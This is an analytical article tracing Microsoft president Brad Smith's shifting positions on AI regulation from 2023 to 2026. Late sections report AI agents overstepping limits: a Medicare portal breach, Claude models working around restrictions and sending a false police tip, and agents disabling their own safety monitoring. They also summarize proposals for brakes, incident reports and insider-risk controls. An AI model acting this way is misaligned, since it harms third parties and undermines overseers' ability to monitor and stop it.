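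The two statements are compatible if the government inspects a model but can't block it. In that case Smith would have kept the pre-release evaluation from his 2023 plan and given up the regulator's veto. That may be reading too much into a few words, because he didn't say whether the reviews would be compulsory or what would happen to a model that did badly.

When Senator John Hickenlooper asked how Microsoft tested its Copilot assistant, Smith described a joint Microsoft and OpenAI board that decided whether a model was safe to deploy. Hickenlooper then asked Altman about voluntary evaluations by independent experts. Altman called outside testing an important part of OpenAI's process, and Smith, asked if he would add anything, said no. Smith supported labels for AI-generated images, video and audio, as he had in 2023, and said that the law should probably ban some abusive deepfakes.

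### Nuclear agreements as a model

Two months later, Smith talked more about danger in an interview with CSIS, *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025). He sat on the think tank's board, and the questions were friendly. He said that every tool can also be a weapon, that a more powerful tool is probably a more formidable weapon, and that the people who create AI therefore have a responsibility to take "proactive steps" to reduce the risk of harm. He described this as a duty of technology companies and did not ask for a law to enforce it.

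Smith wanted legal controls on exports, and he offered the treaties known as 123 Agreements as an "intellectual template" for AI. The United States has shared civilian nuclear technology under these treaties, named after the section of the law that authorizes them, since the 1950s. The receiving country promises not to use the technology for bombs or pass the material on. Smith said that the agreements covered more than 50 countries and had worked well for seven decades. Under his proposal, American companies would export chips to trusted datacenters, with safeguards agreed between governments.

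Smith's comparison covers only part of nuclear regulation. A 123 Agreement helps keep a reactor from contributing to a weapons program, but it doesn't establish that the reactor is safe to run. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does that when it licenses each plant. Smith proposed a similar regulator for AI in his 2023 blueprint, but he left safety licensing out of the comparison in the CSIS interview.

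### Why the emphasis changed

The new administration is an obvious explanation, but it can't be the only one, because Smith had signed the statement with Andreessen and Horowitz before anyone knew who would win the election. Smith was clearly writing for his audience, and he tied many of his requests to something Trump had already done. In January he praised Trump's 2019 executive order on AI. In February he wrote that Vice President JD Vance "got it right" in calling for lighter regulations, and in May he praised recent orders on permits, skilled trades and AI education. GZERO Media's *Trump’s early action on AI* (2025) reported that Smith said Trump could "bring even more energy" to the priorities of the 2019 order, speaking at an event held in partnership with Microsoft at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

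The subject of the May hearing also helps explain why Smith's written testimony concentrated on electricians and permits. The committee had invited him to talk about winning the AI race, whereas the senators in 2023 had asked him about rules. But it doesn't explain the January post, for which Smith chose the subject himself, or his answer when Cruz raised prior approval.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek probably influenced the senators more than it influenced Smith. It released R1, the model that made it famous, on January 20, 2025, more than two weeks after Smith had published his case for competing with China. He told the committee that DeepSeek "wasn't shocking" because it was one of several Chinese startups Microsoft had been following. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave said DeepSeek had made a much broader audience aware of China's abilities. That audience would have been more receptive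 to what Smith was already saying.

Most of the evidence for a commercial motive comes from Microsoft. In his February post, Smith wrote that the company's ability to keep investing at its current level, including in the United States, depended "in important part" on exporting its services. He told CSIS that when he joined Microsoft 32 years earlier, its only real capital spending was on offices and employees' computers. A company that spends $80 billion a year on datacenters has much more to lose from a slow permit or a cap on foreign sales.

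In November 2025 Smith announced that Microsoft's investment in the UAE would total $15.2 billion from 2023 through 2029, including $1.5 billion it had put into G42, the country's state-backed AI company. Smith had joined G42's board the year before, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

Under export licenses from the Biden administration, Microsoft had built up computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more. *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, noted that Trump had said such advanced chips would not leave the United States. Semafor wrote that the shipments would nearly triple Microsoft's computing power in the UAE, but by Microsoft's own figures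 the total would nearly quadruple.

An H100 has roughly three times the power of an A100 by the measure used in US export rules, so the new shipments were equivalent to roughly 20,000 H100s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a single company would have used about two-fifths of the UAE's national allowance, although the rule gave vetted companies ways to exceed it.

Microsoft accepted conditions in return. In April 2024 it and G42 had signed a binding agreement, drafted in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. The agreement committed both companies to meet or exceed US standards on security, export controls and responsible AI, and to follow "Know Your Customer" practices like those Smith had wanted American law to require. Microsoft's work in the UAE had begun in 2023, the year Smith asked Congress to require licenses for AI, so an interest in exports had not stopped him from asking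 for strict rules at home.

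## 2026: Smith asks for binding safety rules again

Smith began 2026 sounding relaxed about the lack of AI laws. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, he said that AI companies could act responsibly without being legally required to, for example in protecting children and dealing with AI's effects on jobs, as Hersey reported in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do* (2026). He said that companies knew what was right, while governments were still debating legislation. He also worried about poorer countries falling behind in using AI, and called the $50 billion Microsoft had just announced for AI in the Global South "not nearly enough".

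Smith may only have meant that companies should act without waiting for legislators. But child safety was an awkward example, because he had told Hawley in 2023 that he wanted a legal obligation on that subject rather than trust.

### Testing by agreement

In May Microsoft signed agreements with two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Microsoft wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that it regularly tests its own models, but that testing for national security and large-scale public safety risks takes expertise that only governments have.

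Microsoft would work with CAISI on adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The company likened this to testing a car's airbags and brakes. Microsoft and the British institute would study how to measure dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations.

Microsoft wrote mostly about research and did not say that either body would test its models before release, but NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI provide for "pre-deployment evaluations". Microsoft had therefore voluntarily accepted pre-release evaluation in the United States. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the center's new name, describes its job as facilitating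 tests and making voluntary agreements. A body with only those powers can warn a developer about a model but can't block its release.

Smith was impatient with calls to slow the technology down. In June, Anthropic published an essay on the benefits of slowing AI development to give society more time. Asked about such warnings, Smith told anyone who wanted a global treaty to "take your foot off the accelerator yourself", according to Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026).

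### Export law and Fable 5

That same month the Commerce Department cited a cybersecurity risk and used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, as Nolan reported in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* (2026), an interview for Fortune. Weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to delay releasing its GPT-5.6 models to the public and to limit early access to partners the government had vetted. By July 9, when the interview appeared, Fable 5 was back online and OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 to everyone.

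By Smith's account, officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market, and Anthropic refused. They then used export controls, which led the company to withdraw it both at home and abroad. Many foreign politicians thought the US government had meant to cut off foreigners specifically. One in France compared the shutdown to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Smith thought instead that the government had wanted to deny the model to everyone.

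He said the government was right to act once it learned of an urgent cybersecurity risk. He disapproved of its use of export controls, but said it had found no other regulatory tool it could use. Legal experts said export controls were never designed for a model that customers around the world use over the internet, and they doubted that the government's action would have survived a court challenge.

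Companies also could not predict what the government would do next. A June executive order had created a voluntary review of models before release and expressly avoided a licensing system. Yet officials had put Anthropic and OpenAI through two different processes within weeks, with no published standard for either. They had not disclosed who counted as a "trusted partner" or which models they would vet in future. Smith called this "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and critics made much the same point in Fortune, saying it looked like a licensing regime without the legislation.

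Smith used this complaint to argue for more law, though an opponent of regulation could have made it too. He said that frontier models need assessment before release and that the government lacked the tools to do it. He wanted the government to avoid being heavy-handed while having "enough of a touch that you can do what needs to be done". That left much open, including whether a regulator should be able to refuse a release, as the Commerce Department had in effect just done.

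Microsoft had a commercial reason to want clear rules. Smith said foreign customers would not buy American services unless they were confident of "continuity of supply". In 2025 he had argued that caps on chip exports would drive such customers to other suppliers. A government that can cut off access to a model overnight gives them a stronger reason to leave.

### The agent incidents

By the autumn, attention had shifted to AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

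On October 9 Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In July one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

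Two days after Anthropic's disclosure, the BBC released a podcast interview in which Smith called for global safety rules. He said that washing machines and every carton of milk in the grocery store are subject to more safety rules than AI. In *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft’s Brad Smith tells the BBC*, Constantin (2026) reported that Smith thought AI was advancing "faster than the speed of safety" and that voluntary pledges were a good step but no longer enough.

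At a summit hosted by Trump, technology leaders had signed a new pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", under which companies run their own security controls. The pledge is not legally enforceable and carries no penalties, according to Sunil (2026) in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*.

### Emergency brakes

Smith asked for a "safety brake or emergency brake" on any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. He wanted one brake at the company running the model and another in the underlying cloud infrastructure. This is close to his 2023 design, which also had two brakes.

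A brake rule limited to systems that control devices or power grids would not have covered the incidents that had made the subject urgent, such as an agent breaking into a health portal or filling in a police form. Smith may have had a wider rule in mind, since *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, mentions the brake without that limit.

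People also have to notice a problem before they can use a brake. On October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A second brake in the cloud would help in such a case only if the cloud company were also monitoring the agent.

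### Incident reports

Of Smith's proposals, a legal requirement to write incident reports best fitted the events. He said that if AI agents "break loose" and get into other people's systems, the victims should be told, as they already are after a data breach. In 2023 he had wanted developers to report problems to the government. The demand that victims be told was new, and it would have given Australia a legal right to the information it waited months for.

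A reporting law's scope would depend on how it defined an incident. A law that covered only break-ins would not have applied to the Philadelphia case, because the model used a form on the police website that was open to the public. Legislators would also have to set a reporting deadline and decide when it starts, since part of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic had noticed what its model had done and could report it.

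### Did Smith call for government sign-off?

Smith described government evaluation before release as the biggest and most important of his measures, but it is also the one on which his position is least clear. The summary above Constantin's article lists "government sign-off before release" as something Smith wants, while the article itself presents as a question whether government evaluators should sign off frontier models. Geo News reports that he wants independent evaluators "able to vet new developments", which would not necessarily give them the power to block a model.

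Smith's comparisons come from three different kinds of regulation, so they don't settle the question. A manufacturer in Europe can generally declare for itself that a washing machine meets the safety rules. Inspectors visit dairies and test samples, but they don't approve each carton of milk. Of the three, only passenger aircraft need a regulator's approval first. Smith also mentioned aircraft to the BBC and had used them as his model in the Senate in 2023.

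The aircraft comparison and the weight Smith gave the measure suggest he leaned toward compulsory sign-off. If so, he was in effect asking for a licensing regime. But he doesn't appear to have used the word "license" in the interview or asked for a new agency. Either would have met more resistance in Washington, where the June executive order had just ruled out formal licensing.

### Why Britain

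In 2023 Smith had looked to Washington for a regulator. By 2026 he thought Britain was best placed to lead, because its AI Security Institute was technically the strongest in the world at testing AI models. "They are the best," he told the BBC. He also saw a diplomatic advantage, because officials in Washington viewed Britain differently from the European Union, whose AI Act regulates AI by level of risk. American politicians might accept rules from Britain that they would reject from the EU.

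Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute, and Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft had been working with the institute itself since May. The Sunak connection doesn't make Smith's assessment wrong, but listeners who heard him praise the institute would have wanted to know about it.

A larger difficulty with Smith's choice is that Britain, the country he wanted to lead on binding rules, was relying on the same sort of voluntary arrangement he had called insufficient. As Geo News noted, the institute sees models before release because developers agree to show them. Britain had not yet decided to give the institute's testers any legal power, though Kanishka Narayan, its AI minister, told Reuters that the government would consider regulating advanced models if the current system proved inadequate.

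On October 13, Smith spoke to reporters in Dublin on the eve of an international AI summit there. He wanted companies and governments to move quickly on "real and effective safety standards", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). In 2023 he had also used "real and effective" to describe the oversight he wanted from a licensing agency. Standards can be voluntary, however, and in Dublin he also stressed that companies needed to "step up and do more".

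### Nadella's emergency brake

Satya Nadella also wrote about an emergency brake, in an essay published on X the day before the BBC released Smith's interview. He argued that a company using an advanced AI model should plan for the possibility that someone has compromised it, and should build in containment from the beginning. Constantin (2026) explained the reasoning in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. Engineers can trace a fault in traditional software to particular code, but they can't trace a model's behavior to its training data or weights. Yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions.

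Nadella proposed treating a model like an employee who has access to important systems and might make a mistake or be influenced by an attacker. Companies already check such an employee's identity, limit what they can access and log what they do. He wanted AI to have the same kinds of controls, located outside the model.

He set out seven principles:

1. No single model should be the only support for an important outcome, or check its own work.
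2. Every meaningful action should leave tamper-proof evidence that a person can read.
3. Companies should test whole systems continually, including against failures and attacks.
4. Each company should decide for itself what a model can access and do.
5. Audits should not depend on the model under review.
6. An authorized person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task.
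7. When a system fails or someone compromises it, the company should tell those affected.

The last two look like Smith's brake and incident reports, but Nadella presented them as good engineering, while Smith wanted them required by law. Nadella's brake is also wider, covering any advanced model a company deploys, whatever the model controls. A company that followed his advice could stop an agent that was moving around someone else's website, but it would face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

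Sunil read the essay as pushing back against Trump's call for AI companies to regulate themselves, because Nadella wanted stronger industry standards. That reading seems generous, since standards that an industry writes and applies to itself are still a form of self-regulation, though more demanding than each company making its own rules. In September, the company's Microsoft AI division had already released a 37-page draft code of conduct on keeping humans in control of superintelligence, which is meant to guide its model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

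### Responses, and the bills in Congress

The main suspicion about executives who ask for restraint is that they have something to gain. Geo News reported a debate over whether those calling for a slowdown wanted rules that would preserve their lead, hoped to prevent a wider government backlash, or simply needed to cut their spending. Cutting spending is an unlikely motive for Smith, who in June had mocked the idea of a slowdown. Preserving a lead is more plausible. Microsoft already had testing agreements with two governments, so compulsory evaluation would burden it less than it would burden a newcomer.

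Others disagreed with the substance of Smith's proposals. Altman favored light regulation and said AI's benefits justified accepting some risks, but not "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, which went further than anything Smith proposed.

Smith could have attached his measures to legislation already being drafted. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before introducing it (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Illinois had passed a safety bill for frontier models shortly before, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

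Under the draft, auditors would have full access to the leading labs' records, staff and systems. Before releasing a model, a lab would have to publish which risks it had assessed, what it found and what it did in response. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that CAISI would oversee these requirements with $300 million over three years. The audit and disclosure rules and a freeze on the broadest state powers over AI would then expire unless Congress renewed them.

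These rules would require a lab to disclose its safety work before release, but not to wait for a government evaluator's approval. The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, which would require testing before deployment, is closer to what Smith described to the BBC.

The clearest signals about Microsoft's position come from BSA, a software trade association it belongs to. BSA (2026) welcomed the Obernolte and Trahan draft as "credible and substantive". In a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA asked for a single national standard and for frontier-model rules that target "material national security risks" without burdening less advanced models. In 2023, Smith had also wanted to spare less advanced models. But BSA speaks for dozens of companies, including OpenAI and IBM, so its letter is weak evidence of what Microsoft would accept on its own.

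Smith does not appear to have endorsed either bill by early December, or turned the October measures into a detailed proposal like the 2023 blueprint. The posts listed on Microsoft's *Responsible AI* page for the rest of October were about education and AI literacy.
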